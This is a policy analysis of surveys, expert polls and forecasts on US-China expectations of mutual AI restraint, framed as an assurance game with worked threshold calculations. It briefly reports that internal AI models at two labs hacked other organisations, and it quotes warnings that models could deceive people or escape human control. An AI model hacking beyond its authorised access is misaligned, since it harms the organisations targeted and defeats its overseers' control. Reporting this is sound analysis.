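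Some students may also have not supported the pause because the strongest models in April 2024 were American, so a pause would have kept China in second place. Others may have liked the idea but doubted that anyone would obey it. Cooperation also need not involve slowing down, and at least a quarter of the sample thought AI would be unsafe without US-China cooperation but did not support the pause.

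An earlier Chinese survey gives some idea of how common the doubt about compliance was. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, runs both the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI) in Beijing and the Academy's centre for AI ethics and governance (CAIEG). In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Zeng signed it, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), and his two centres put the proposal to 566 people in an anonymous online questionnaire, with answers up to 4 April 2023. CLAI and CAIEG's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports these answers:

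| Answer to the open letter | Share |
|---|---|
| Pause systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% |
| Pause all research on large AI models | 5.65% |
| Do not pause | 30.57% |
| A pause would not be effective | 29.51% |

Almost as many people doubted that a pause would work as opposed it outright. Some explained that truly stopping was impossible, or that the call for a pause was just for show. These doubts are the closest either Chinese survey comes to recording an expectation about how others would behave, but respondents did not say whether they meant American laboratories, Chinese ones or both. Some may only have thought six months too short. Corvino and Li did not include doubt that a pause would work as an answer, so students who held that view had to oppose a pause, support it anyway or stay neutral. Their 43.29 percent may therefore include many people who doubted a pause would work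 rather than disliked the idea.

CLAI and CAIEG do not explain how they recruited people, and their sample was not a cross-section of the country. Respondents came from most provinces, but 92 percent already knew about very large AI models, and 85 percent had used products built on them. The subgroups were small. Among people who work on large models, 45.71 percent opposed a pause and 81.43 percent wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance. Those percentages match 32 and 57 people out of 70, and a group that small would have a margin of error of about 12 points even in a random sample.

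Overall, 90.81 percent of respondents supported the mandatory framework, as did 82.66 percent of those who opposed the pause. The question covered every large model used in services to society, so it concerned rules for domestic products. Like the students, respondents wanted government oversight of a technology they also wanted to keep developing.

### How American answers compare

Several American polls from the same month found much more support for a pause. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine percent said they would, and 13 percent were opposed.

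Critics pointed out that the question gave only the signatories' view, so between 7 and 11 April YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three wordings. Support was 57 percent with no arguments, 61 percent with the original text, and 60 percent with a reply from critics added. Each group had only about 330 people, so the difference between any two had a margin of error of about 7 points, and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Support with the original text was also 8 points lower than it had been a few days earlier, possibly because YouGov had changed the order of the questions or because the letter was no longer fresh news.

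Corvino and Li modelled their poll on one by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which told 2,444 Americans that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed with it. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51 percent of adults supported a pause.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | For a pause | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | 69% | 13% |
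| YouGov, three wordings | 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | 57–61% | 19–22% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | 51% | 25% |
| CLAI and CAIEG | To 4 April 2023 | 566 people in China | 33% | 31% |
| Corvino and Li | 18–20 April 2024 | 1,028 students in Beijing | 35% | 43% |

The Rethink Priorities survey and Corvino and Li's are the fairest pair to compare, because both offered a neutral answer and about a fifth of people chose it in each. Support was 16 points lower among the Chinese students, and opposition was 18 points higher. The student question was plainer and didn't mention the open letter, but support hardly changed when YouGov removed the letter from its own question.

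Differences in date and age are harder to rule out as explanations. The Chinese students answered a year later, when the letter was no longer news, and they attended elite universities, while the American sample represented all adults. Elite students in America also differ from the American public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares responses to the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national poll in July 2023, 70 percent of American voters agreed, compared with about 40 percent of students in the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) by Hirabayashi and colleagues. That gap is larger than the one between the Chinese students and American adults on a pause, so being an elite student could account for much of what looks like a national difference. Asking students at Harvard and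 Tsinghua the pause question in the same week would help separate the effect of nationality from those of date and student status.

The students' nationality probably explains some of their optimism about AI. Corvino and Li cite a 2022 Ipsos survey in which 78 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 35 percent of Americans, said that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The figure for the students they surveyed was 80 percent.

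None of these American questions mentioned China. American support has lasted, at least for milder versions. In a summer 2025 survey of 1,509 adults, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67 percent favoured pausing AI that could outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place, and 16 percent opposed it. No one seems to have asked Chinese students the question again.

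### Whether the students said what they thought

Corvino and Li acknowledge that people in China may give approved answers out of fear of the state, a practice political scientists call preference falsification. They kept most of the questions away from politics but identify two as sensitive, one on government regulation and one on cooperation with the United States. On both, most students gave the answer that matches Beijing's position. Students did not give their names, but they did provide WeChat IDs so that Corvino and Li could pay them, and a cautious student might well have assumed that the authorities could trace the answers.

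Corvino and Li defend their findings by noting that support for regulating AI is also high in the United States, where nobody has to fear disagreeing. Rethink Priorities put that support at 70 percent. The argument is weaker for cooperation, because they have no comparable American figure. The closest is a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll in which 59 percent of Americans supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare, but that poll measured a policy preference rather than a belief about what safety requires.

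If as few as 18 percent of the students who called cooperation necessary did not mean it, the true share would fall just below half. It would still be well above the 25.68 percent who thought AI would be safe without cooperation, unless more students than that were insincere and nearly all of them actually held this other view. Corvino and Li cite experiments on how often Chinese citizens conceal their opinions, but they did not test for concealment in their own survey.

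The question about pausing AI may have been more political than the paper suggests. China's leaders regard AI as one of eight technologies critical to modernising the country, so a student looking for the safe answer could reasonably have opposed a pause. There is least reason to doubt the students' sincerity on the question about human extinction, because there was no obvious official line on it.

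### Newer surveys of students and specialists

The students' views may have changed since the survey. Corvino and Li surveyed them a month before the first official US-China talks on AI, and nine months before DeepSeek's chatbot topped the American app stores. A student who thought in 2024 that a pause would lock in an American lead might think differently now that many Americans believe China is ahead.

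No newer survey seems to have asked Chinese students, AI researchers or company staff what they expect of the United States. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey of specialists, collected 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024. About 300 of those who named a country worked in China, but the paper does not report their answers separately. The questionnaire was available only in English and went to people who had published papers in English.

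Asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible, 29 percent of researchers said yes and about four in ten said no, Tech Brew (2025) reports. They were not asked whether a rival's behaviour would change their answer. When researchers wrote down their biggest worry about AI, only 0.2 percent of answers, from roughly seven people, concerned international competition or conflict. Researchers may consider a race unlikely, or may find other problems more pressing.

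*China Is Making Most Effective Use of AI in Research* (Jin, 2025) describes a 2025 study, with a large Chinese component, of how scientists use AI tools in their own work.

Public statements by senior Chinese scientists are easier to find than surveys, and they express more worry than the students did. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects statements from leading figures in both countries and finds concern on each side about AI escaping human control. According to MIRI, Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist at Tsinghua, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". But these scientists chose to speak publicly, so their statements don't show how many colleagues agree with them.

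The students' support for cooperation may not extend to the wider Chinese public. Chinese respondents in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey on AI regulation in several countries, preferred national to international rules, while Americans had no clear preference. People who prefer national rules could still support an agreement with Washington, but they would probably be wary of one that gave an international body power over Chinese laboratories.

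## What the Chinese public expects of the United States

Outside the universities, researchers have asked Chinese people many questions about the United States but hardly any about American AI. Three teams surveyed the Chinese public on foreign affairs in 2025. None of their published reports includes a question on whether the United States would restrain its AI development alone, in return for Chinese restraint, or under an agreement. In assurance game terms, nobody has published an estimate of p for the Chinese public. The surveys do show how hostile people consider the United States, what they want Beijing to do about it, and whether they expect Washington to compromise on trade.

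### Cooperation and limits in a telephone survey

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center, a non-profit founded by former US President Jimmy Carter, used the most rigorous sampling method of the three. Interviewers for the research organisation NORC dialled random mobile numbers in mainland China between 25 April and 16 June 2025 and questioned 1,002 adults. The margin of error is 4.12 points, wider than the usual 3 because the sample was less precise than a simple random one. The Star's *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry* (2025) reports that the survey team warned that self-censorship had probably influenced some answers.

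*Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues) reports that 17 percent of respondents considered the United States a friend of China and 83 percent did not. Most respondents still did not want confrontation. The Chicago Council asked 2,148 Americans a matching policy question in July 2025, and *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* (Smeltz and Dong) compares the answers.

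| Preferred approach to the other country | Chinese public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate when appropriate and limit its power when appropriate | 61% | 60% |
| Friendly cooperation | 23% | 18% |
| Actively limit its power | 15% | 18% |

The match is striking, but the most popular answer is so vague that people who disagreed completely about AI could have chosen it. "When appropriate" could mean "when the other side cooperates too", which would be an assurance preference, or "when it suits us".

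Opinion also shifted during the survey, after the two governments announced a trade-war truce on 12 May. The share calling the United States a friend rose from 13 to 20 percent, and support for a policy of friendly cooperation rose from 18 to 28 percent. The overall figures imply that roughly half of the interviews came after the truce. With groups of about 500, a difference would have a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so the rise in support for cooperation is probably real, but the rise in the share calling the United States a friend could just barely be chance. NORC did not assign people at random to early or late interviews, so those who answered later may have differed in other ways. Even so, the results suggest that Chinese views of the United States respond to American actions.

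People who thought the United States had the stronger economy were more likely to favor friendly cooperation (32 percent, against 23 percent overall), while those who thought China was stronger were more likely to favor limiting American power (25 percent, against 15 percent). This fits the idea that the weaker side has more to gain from an agreement. But graduates were more likely to rate the American economy as stronger, so education may explain some of the pattern.

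In *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership or Global Dominance*, Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues report that 48 percent of Chinese respondents wanted China to share world leadership, 41 percent wanted it to be dominant, and 11 percent wanted it to have no leadership role. When the Chicago Council last asked Americans, in 2023, only 22 percent wanted the United States to dominate. Someone who wants dominance may prefer to race while the rival holds back rather than have both sides show restraint, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the question was about world leadership in general. Of the Chinese respondents, 77 percent also agreed that China should be readier to decide global problems within the United Nations, even if it sometimes had to compromise.

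### Which China Pulse figures cover everyone

China Pulse, a twice-yearly survey by the Carter Center and Emory University, covered 2,506 adults between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026. A Chinese survey company drew them from its own panel, using quotas to match the population by age, gender and region. This method is weaker than random dialling, but the larger sample allows more detailed comparisons.

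*Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports that 73 percent of respondents agreed that "the United States poses a threat to China's national security" (in translation), while 14 percent disagreed. In a pilot the previous summer, 61 percent agreed with an almost identical statement. Respondents' average feeling towards the United States, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 37 to 34 between the two surveys.

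The researchers then asked what made the United States a threat. They attribute the answers to the Chinese public in their key findings, but the percentages cover only people who had already called the United States a threat. Multiplying each percentage by 0.73 gives the share of the whole sample that saw a threat and named that source.

| Source of the threat | Among those who saw a threat | Among all respondents |
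|---|---|---|
| American position on Taiwan | 83% | 61% |
| American influence on international economics and trade | 80% | 58% |
| American cultural influence | 46% | 34% |
| American political values | 31% | 23% |

Zeller and colleagues do not apply this restriction to their figures on common interests. Three-quarters of the public thought the two countries had common interests in economics and trade, 71 percent in global security, and 68 percent in technological innovation. So at least 41 percent of respondents considered the United States a threat and also saw a common interest in innovation, even if everyone who saw no threat was among the 68 percent.

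That last answer is the closest either of China Pulse's briefs on the United States comes to AI. Respondents could have meant joint research, Chinese access to American chips, or shared safety standards. People can also see a common interest without expecting the other side to act on it. The survey had 50 questions, many more than the briefs report, so the team may have relevant unpublished answers.

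### The AI questions in Tsinghua's survey

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University included AI in its 2025 survey. It collected 2,000 valid responses online in July and September, with quotas for gender, age, region and urban or rural residence. In CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), respondents rated the threat to China from each of 17 security challenges, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Two of the challenges concerned AI, and two others concerned rivalry with the United States or access to technology.

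| Challenge | Average score | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|---|
| US-China strategic competition | 3.60 | about 60% |
| Technological blockade and decoupling against China | 3.28 | about 44% |
| Use of AI in the nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | about 34% |
| Uncontrolled general AI and super AI becoming a reality | 2.86 | about 30% |

The shares are approximate because CISS's published percentages add up to nearly 103. Uncontrolled AI ranked thirteenth of the 17 challenges, while competition with the United States ranked first. This ordering could favour racing, because a person who worries more about falling behind America than about losing control of AI has less to gain from mutual restraint. But the AI item does not say who would build the uncontrolled system, so someone who gave it a 5 might have been thinking of an American laboratory, a Chinese one, or both.

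CISS also asked what mattered most in relations between the two countries. Only 7.65 percent chose technological competition, while 51.95 percent chose economic and trade interests. Respondents may have seen little danger in the technology race, or they may have thought of chips and AI as part of the economic contest.

On America's intentions, 78.84 percent agreed that its strategy was to contain China's development and rise. Only 12.95 percent thought it wanted healthy competition, and 14.88 percent thought it hoped to cooperate for common prosperity. These figures need some care because they combine people who had just read a news report with people who had not. As an experiment, CISS had three groups read positive, negative or neutral news about trade before answering, while a control group read nothing. The control group gave the United States 41 points out of 100, the negative-news group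 35, the positive-news group 48 and the neutral-news group 50.

The experiment shows again that attitudes to America can shift with the news. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) notes that in May 2026 the two countries' leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Chicago Council, China Pulse and CISS surveys had all finished by then, so respondents' answers may have changed since.

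### Optimism about AI and the appeal of restraint

Chinese people are much more positive about AI itself. A 2026 University College London survey found that their views of it were very favourable, with under 10 percent worried about jobs. Qian, in *China’s AI optimism isn’t what it seems*, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans.

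The low figure for job worries is hard to reconcile with other surveys. The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of about 11,800 professionals by the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing, in which 85.5 percent said they might lose their jobs to AI within three years. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* reports that nearly 80 percent of interviewees in a Tencent Research Institute study feared that AI would devalue their skills.

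The choice of respondents probably affects the results. ChinaTalk estimates that 72 percent of Chinese workers have jobs that require physical presence, such as factory or delivery work, compared with 47 percent in the United States. A survey of professionals leaves most of these workers out. People can also think they might lose their jobs but not name that as a worry. Another explanation, from Qian, is that Chinese people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s learned to treat such upheavals as inevitable, so what looks like enthusiasm may be an effort to keep up.

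If the optimism is genuine, it affects the payoffs. Mutual restraint is less attractive to someone who expects AI to bring large benefits and little danger. In the first worked example, the threshold belief was two-thirds. If an optimist values mutual restraint at only 3.2 instead of 4, just above the 3 for racing alone, the threshold becomes

p* = 2 / (0.2 + 2) = 0.91.

She would want China to hold back only if she were at least 91 percent sure that America would do the same. If she valued mutual restraint at less than 3, no level of confidence would be enough. But this calculation doesn't measure what she expects America to do. Two people who are equally pleased with their chatbots could put the chance of American restraint at 10 percent and 90 percent.

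What the restraint would cover also matters. Most people know AI through products they use at work or on their phones. An agreement that limited only the most powerful new systems would not affect those products, so an optimist might give up very little by supporting it. Fear for one's job is an equally unreliable guide to support for restraint, since a worried office worker may want employers to adopt AI more slowly and still want China to have the best models.

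### Whether people who see a threat expect a race

Seventy-three percent of Chinese people see the United States as a threat, but this does not mean that most expect it to race. A hostile country may keep an agreement because it too fears what would happen without one. Inspections can also make up for a lack of trust, as they could for Americans who distrust China.

Suppose a Chinese respondent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the United States is hostile. She thinks a friendly America would keep an AI agreement with probability 0.9, and a hostile one with probability 0.1 if nobody could check. Her estimate of American compliance is then

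p = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

Now add inspections that she trusts, so that she thinks even a hostile America would comply with probability 0.7. Her estimate rises to

p = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74.

The first estimate is well below the two-thirds threshold and the second is above it, though her opinion of American intentions has not changed. A survey that measures only hostility could not show which estimate a respondent held.

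China Pulse allows a partial test of the inference, because the same 2,506 people also said how they thought the trade conflict would end. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, report these predictions:

| Expected outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| A balanced agreement with low tariffs on both sides | 57% |
| Great concessions by the United States | 29% |
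| No compromise | 9% |
| Great concessions by China | 5% |

On trade, 86 percent expected the United States to accept a balanced deal or make great concessions, and 73 percent agreed that the United States was a threat. Even if the other 27 percent all expected compromise, at least 59 percent of all respondents must have seen the United States as a threat and still expected it to compromise on trade.

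Asked why there would be an agreement, 45 percent said high tariffs would cost both sides too much, and 29 percent said inflation would force Washington to back down. Both reasons rely on American self-interest rather than goodwill. Opinion of the United States was also mostly unfavourable in the Carter Center and Emory's 2024 poll, but *Sovereignty, Security and U.S.-China Relations*, by Zeller, Sexton and colleagues, found that most people considered peaceful and friendly relations important for China's economic development.

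The belief that America wants to contain China is more damaging than general hostility. Someone who holds it may see an American proposal to slow AI development as another way to keep China behind, and may expect Washington to exempt its own laboratories. The CISS survey doesn't measure how many people reason this way. It found that 47 percent of respondents were optimistic about US-China relations over the next five years and 22.6 percent were pessimistic. At least a quarter of the sample must have been optimistic even though they thought America wanted to contain China.

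### How far the trade answers apply to AI

Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and harm with harm. The trade survey measured the second well. In it, 62 percent wanted China to retaliate if the United States started another trade war, even at a cost to China's own economy. Two-thirds supported restrictions on exports such as rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for many advanced products, and 58 percent supported tariffs on American goods. The published results do not show whether people would want China to cut its tariffs if the United States cut its own first, or whether they would expect the United States to follow a Chinese cut. Questions about these tariff cuts would be the direct equivalents of the missing AI questions.

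Respondents who predicted a balanced deal were also only forecasting how the conflict would end. They could expect the two presidents to sign an agreement and one of them to break it a year later. The truce the two presidents reached in Busan, South Korea, may have encouraged optimism as well, since it came in the October week when interviewing began or shortly before.

Trade differs from AI in a way that makes trust much cheaper. Customs officers see a new tariff at once, and the other country can answer it within weeks, so a government that keeps its tariffs low while its rival cheats loses little. Suppose that being cheated is worth 1.8 in trade instead of 0, with the other payoffs as in the first worked example. The threshold is then

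p* = (2 − 1.8) / ((4 − 3) + (2 − 1.8)) = 0.2 / 1.2 = 0.17.

A Chinese respondent who thought America was 50 percent likely to keep its word would favour a trade truce, but would favour racing in AI if she had to be two-thirds sure before choosing restraint there. She might also trust America less on AI, because a laboratory can hide a training run more easily than a government can hide a tariff. On trade, 45 percent expected mutual harm to bring both sides to an agreement. That harm would be harder to see in AI, because tariffs hurt exporters and shoppers immediately, whereas the danger from uncontrolled AI is disputed and may lie years ahead.

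The survey also asked how China should respond if the United States kept restricting chip exports to China. This question is closer to AI, and the answers are less encouraging. Forty percent chose restricting rare earths, 35 percent investing more in China's own semiconductor industry, 21 percent getting around the rules through third countries, and only 4 percent negotiating with the United States.

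That 4 percent probably understates support for a deal, because respondents apparently had to pick one answer, and retaliation can be a way to start negotiations. In the CISS survey, around 70 percent of those who supported trade countermeasures cited negotiating leverage as one reason. But when asked about the hardware that advanced AI depends on, three-quarters of China Pulse's respondents preferred retaliation or self-sufficiency. Chinese people who expect America to compromise over soybeans may not expect it to compromise over computing power.

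## What foreign-policy experts and officials expect

Unlike members of the public, some of the foreign-policy specialists who answer surveys might negotiate an AI agreement or advise those who do. Two surveys of such specialists come close to the question of whether China would hold back, but neither covers promises about AI. One is about AI governance, and the other is about promises on other subjects. Most respondents to each survey were based in North America.

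### What experts expect of AI governance by 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, emailed a survey to its members and to members of an international network of foreign-policy institutes. Between 30 April and 16 June 2026 it received 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 80 percent expected AI governance to have little coherence by 2035.

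Respondents answered on a slider. A score of 100 meant full coherence, with all major countries following common, enforced rules, and the other end meant each ran its own competing system. The mean was 32 and the median 29.

A score of 32 does not mean a 32 percent chance of an agreement, because experts might choose it for different reasons. One might expect a patchwork of modest common rules, while another might think a full treaty is possible but unlikely. Coherence also differs from restraint, so an expert could fairly give governance a low score even if the race had stopped. This could happen if the United States and China capped their most powerful systems but kept different laws on privacy and chatbots.

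CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked respondents to suppose that a binding multilateral framework emerges by 2035 and to pick who had driven it. More chose a US-China agreement than any other option. The alternatives included the European Union, the United Nations, and the United States with its close partners. Because the question assumed a framework, the answers don't show whether respondents expect one.

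The likeliest route to an unlikely event is still unlikely. Suppose an expert sees a 10 percent chance of a binding framework and, if one emerges, a 50 percent chance that a US-China agreement drove it. She then gives that whole sequence a probability of

0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

Her estimate for a US-China agreement of any kind could be higher, since the two governments might make a deal that never spreads to other countries. The questionnaire also asked how likely a binding treaty with verification was by 2035, on a five-point scale from very unlikely to very likely. That question measures expectations better, but Brandt and Segal's written summary doesn't include the responses to it or the size of the plurality for a US-China agreement.

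More than 70 percent of the experts thought a serious AI accident within three years would make governance more coherent, while 53 percent thought a US-China conflict would fragment it. The survey closed in mid-June. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal models had hacked other organisations. Experts who consider those incidents serious accidents might now be more optimistic about common rules.

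Respondents also expected, by 54 percent to 46, that dozens of states and other actors, rather than two or three, would be able to build the most advanced AI by 2035. If they are right, many others could continue even if the United States and China held back. Mutual restraint would then be worth less to both countries, and each would need more confidence in the other before holding back. But this majority depends on the age mix of the respondents. Only 32 percent of those aged 65 or over expected capability to stay concentrated, compared with 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49, and the older group made up 41 percent of the respondents who gave their age.

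A more serious limitation is where the respondents were based. Of the roughly 230 who gave personal details, 84 percent were in North America and 3 percent, or about seven people, were in East Asia and the Pacific, a region that also includes Japan, South Korea and Australia. The results therefore describe what specialists based mostly in North America expect, and contain almost nothing about what Chinese specialists expect of the United States.

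### Whether each side would keep its promises

In an online survey from 1 to 18 December 2025, the China Power Project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, asked directly about promises. The 79 respondents were former US officials and China specialists. Most had more than 20 years of experience and were proficient in Mandarin. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports what they expected of the trade deal that Presidents Trump and Xi had just made in Busan.

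| Expected outcome of the Busan deal | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Both sides keep some commitments and fall short on others | just over half |
| Neither side is likely to meet its commitments | 34% |
| The United States meets its commitments and China does not | 13% |
| Both sides keep all their commitments | 3% |
| China meets its commitments and the United States does not | 0% |

The larger pattern in the experts' answers is doubt about both governments. About 87 percent gave the two countries the same verdict, whether good, bad or mixed. Lin and colleagues conclude that the experts were "much more skeptical" of China, and none of the experts expected China alone to keep its word. The 2024 poll in which 74 percent of American voters had no trust in Chinese compliance could not have shown doubt about both governments, because it covered only China.

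The experts had a precedent for doubting China, which bought only 58 percent of the American exports it had promised to buy under a trade deal from Trump's first term. Their forecast of partial compliance looks reasonable so far. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (November 2026) reported that Washington was still pressing for what the two sides had agreed the year before, while Beijing made larger farm purchases conditional on tariff cuts.

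Partial compliance would be much less useful in an AI agreement than in a trade deal. American farmers still sell a lot of soybeans if China buys only 58 percent of what it promised. But if China shuts down most of its large training runs and secretly completes one, it may gain nearly all of the advantage that the agreement was meant to prevent. An expert who expects both sides to keep "some" of their commitments could therefore support a trade deal but reject an AI deal.

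The CSIS survey also contains some of the few published measures of second-order belief, or what people think the rival believes about their own country. About half the experts thought China saw the United States as a strategic competitor, and almost as many thought China saw it as an adversary. Only 5 percent thought China saw it as a normal partner, and none thought China saw it as a close one. 77 percent thought Beijing believed Washington would make at least minor concessions on Taiwan, and 68 percent agreed that Beijing considered the United States less committed to defending the island than a year earlier.

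These answers could affect an estimate of p, the probability that China would restrain itself if the United States did. An American who thinks Beijing sees the United States as an adversary may expect it to treat an offer to slow down as a trick. The Taiwan answers could raise or lower the estimate. If China sees American commitments as negotiable, it may doubt a promise of restraint, or it may conclude that it can make deals with the United States. CSIS did not ask whether Beijing thinks the United States would keep an AI agreement. It also did not ask Chinese officials matching questions, so nobody can tell how accurate the experts' guesses were.

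### Probability forecasts of an agreement

Forecasting platforms collect numerical probabilities for defined events, which the expert surveys did not. On Metaculus, where volunteers predict future events, the community forecast on 4 June 2026 was a 9 percent chance that the United States and China would reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. About 144 people had apparently contributed.

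Older forecasts concern a looser treaty, one that "controls or monitors" AI development. In July 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) put the chance that both countries would belong to one by 2030 at 19 percent. The figures from October 2024 were nearly identical. But Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, which asked whether both countries would *sign* such a treaty, produced much higher figures.

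| Event | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries are party to a treaty | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both countries are party to a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both countries have signed a treaty | December 2024 | 35% | 58% | 70% |

A president can sign a treaty that the Senate then refuses to approve, which could explain some of the gap between the signing and joining forecasts. But the 2024 figures for 2040 together imply that in nearly half the cases where both countries sign, at least one of them never joins. It seems more likely that different people answered the two questions, or that few of them thought hard about events 16 years away, than that forecasters believe this. Whatever the reason, a 33-point difference between two such similar questions is a reason not to rely heavily on any of these numbers.

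Even a precise forecast of an agreement would not be an estimate of p, because an agreement takes two governments. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Washington will seriously offer to limit its own AI, and a 90 percent chance that Beijing would accept if it did. Her forecast for an agreement is 9 percent, the same as the Metaculus figure, yet she is very confident in Chinese restraint. A forecaster who reversed the two probabilities would also arrive at 9 percent. Readers therefore can't tell from the Metaculus figure which government forecasters think is more likely to prevent a deal.

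Metaculus's conditional questions could separate the two. In these, forecasters give one probability supposing that an event happens and another supposing that it does not. If they estimated the chance of a Chinese slowdown with and without an American one, they would be estimating both p and q, where q is the chance that China restrains itself while the United States races. No platform seems to have run that pair of questions. The closest exercise is in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), in which professional forecasters judged how likely various US-China confidence-building measures were to succeed. It concerned AI in the command of nuclear weapons rather than the pace of AI development.

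### What an American official has claimed about China

On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, rejected the idea of a pause. The Center for American Progress quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Bessent's sentence could mean at least three things: that China won't pause while the United States is racing, that it wouldn't pause even if the United States went first, or that it wouldn't keep a pause that both had signed. The first is about q, and only the other two imply a low p. The Center for American Progress notes a related ambiguity. Bessent's reason for refusing was Chinese refusal, but it is unclear whether Chinese cooperation would change his mind.

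His other remarks that day suggest that it might not. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports him as saying that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter". In the notation of the assurance game, he gives S, the payoff from restraining alone, a very low value. Suppose S is −18 instead of 0, with the other payoffs as in the first worked example (4 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone and 2 for a mutual race). The threshold belief is then

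p* = (2 + 18) / ((4 − 3) + (2 + 18)) = 20/21, or about 95 percent.

An official with these payoffs would race even if he thought China was 90 percent likely to pause. He gave his claim about the Chinese as the reason, but it would have almost no effect on his decision.

Bessent has also spoken about prospects for cooperation. In May, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported him as saying that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. On 10 November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). He added that Americans should have "no illusions" about their differences with China. These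 statements are consistent with the September claim, since a government can share test methods and still refuse to slow down. But the September speech alone makes American expectations look bleaker than the whole record suggests.

### What laboratory staff and Chinese experts have said

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,300 people signed and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. According to the Center for American Progress, the signatories warned that AI development might become too fast for humans to control, and urged the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not define how this pacing would work.

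The letter is good evidence that many people who build these systems value mutual restraint highly, but weaker evidence that they expect China to reciprocate. An engineer could sign because she thinks Beijing is likely to agree, or because she thinks even a 10 percent chance is worth trying. The companies attached their own conditions. Anthropic favoured a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and neither company formally paused in the meantime. A company with assurance preferences would be expected to act this way if it doubted that the others would stop, but a company that simply preferred to keep going could act the same way.

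On the Chinese side, the fullest collection of views comes from the newsletter of Concordia AI, a consultancy on AI safety based in Beijing. After Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises what specialists had published around the visit:

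- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommended narrow areas where both sides clearly share a risk, such as safety evaluation and the reporting of incidents.
- Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the agreement of 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. He proposed more detailed rules and the inclusion of other nuclear powers.
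- Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that the harder each side seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become. She insisted on reciprocity, and said China would not accept compliance rules that the United States had defined alone.
- The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank, argued that only China and the United States have the capacity to bring about effective international governance.

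All four published between 11 and 14 May, before the visit was over, so they were not reacting to the announced dialogue. They were also recommending policies rather than predicting American behaviour. Their tone can fairly be called "cautiously optimistic", but that does not mean they believed the United States would slow down. Xiao's advice to aim low and Cai's insistence on reciprocity suggest that both worried it would not. American specialists are also divided over how much to attempt. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that constrain Chinese AI and, modestly, American AI, whereas Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* favours exchanging information before negotiating limits.

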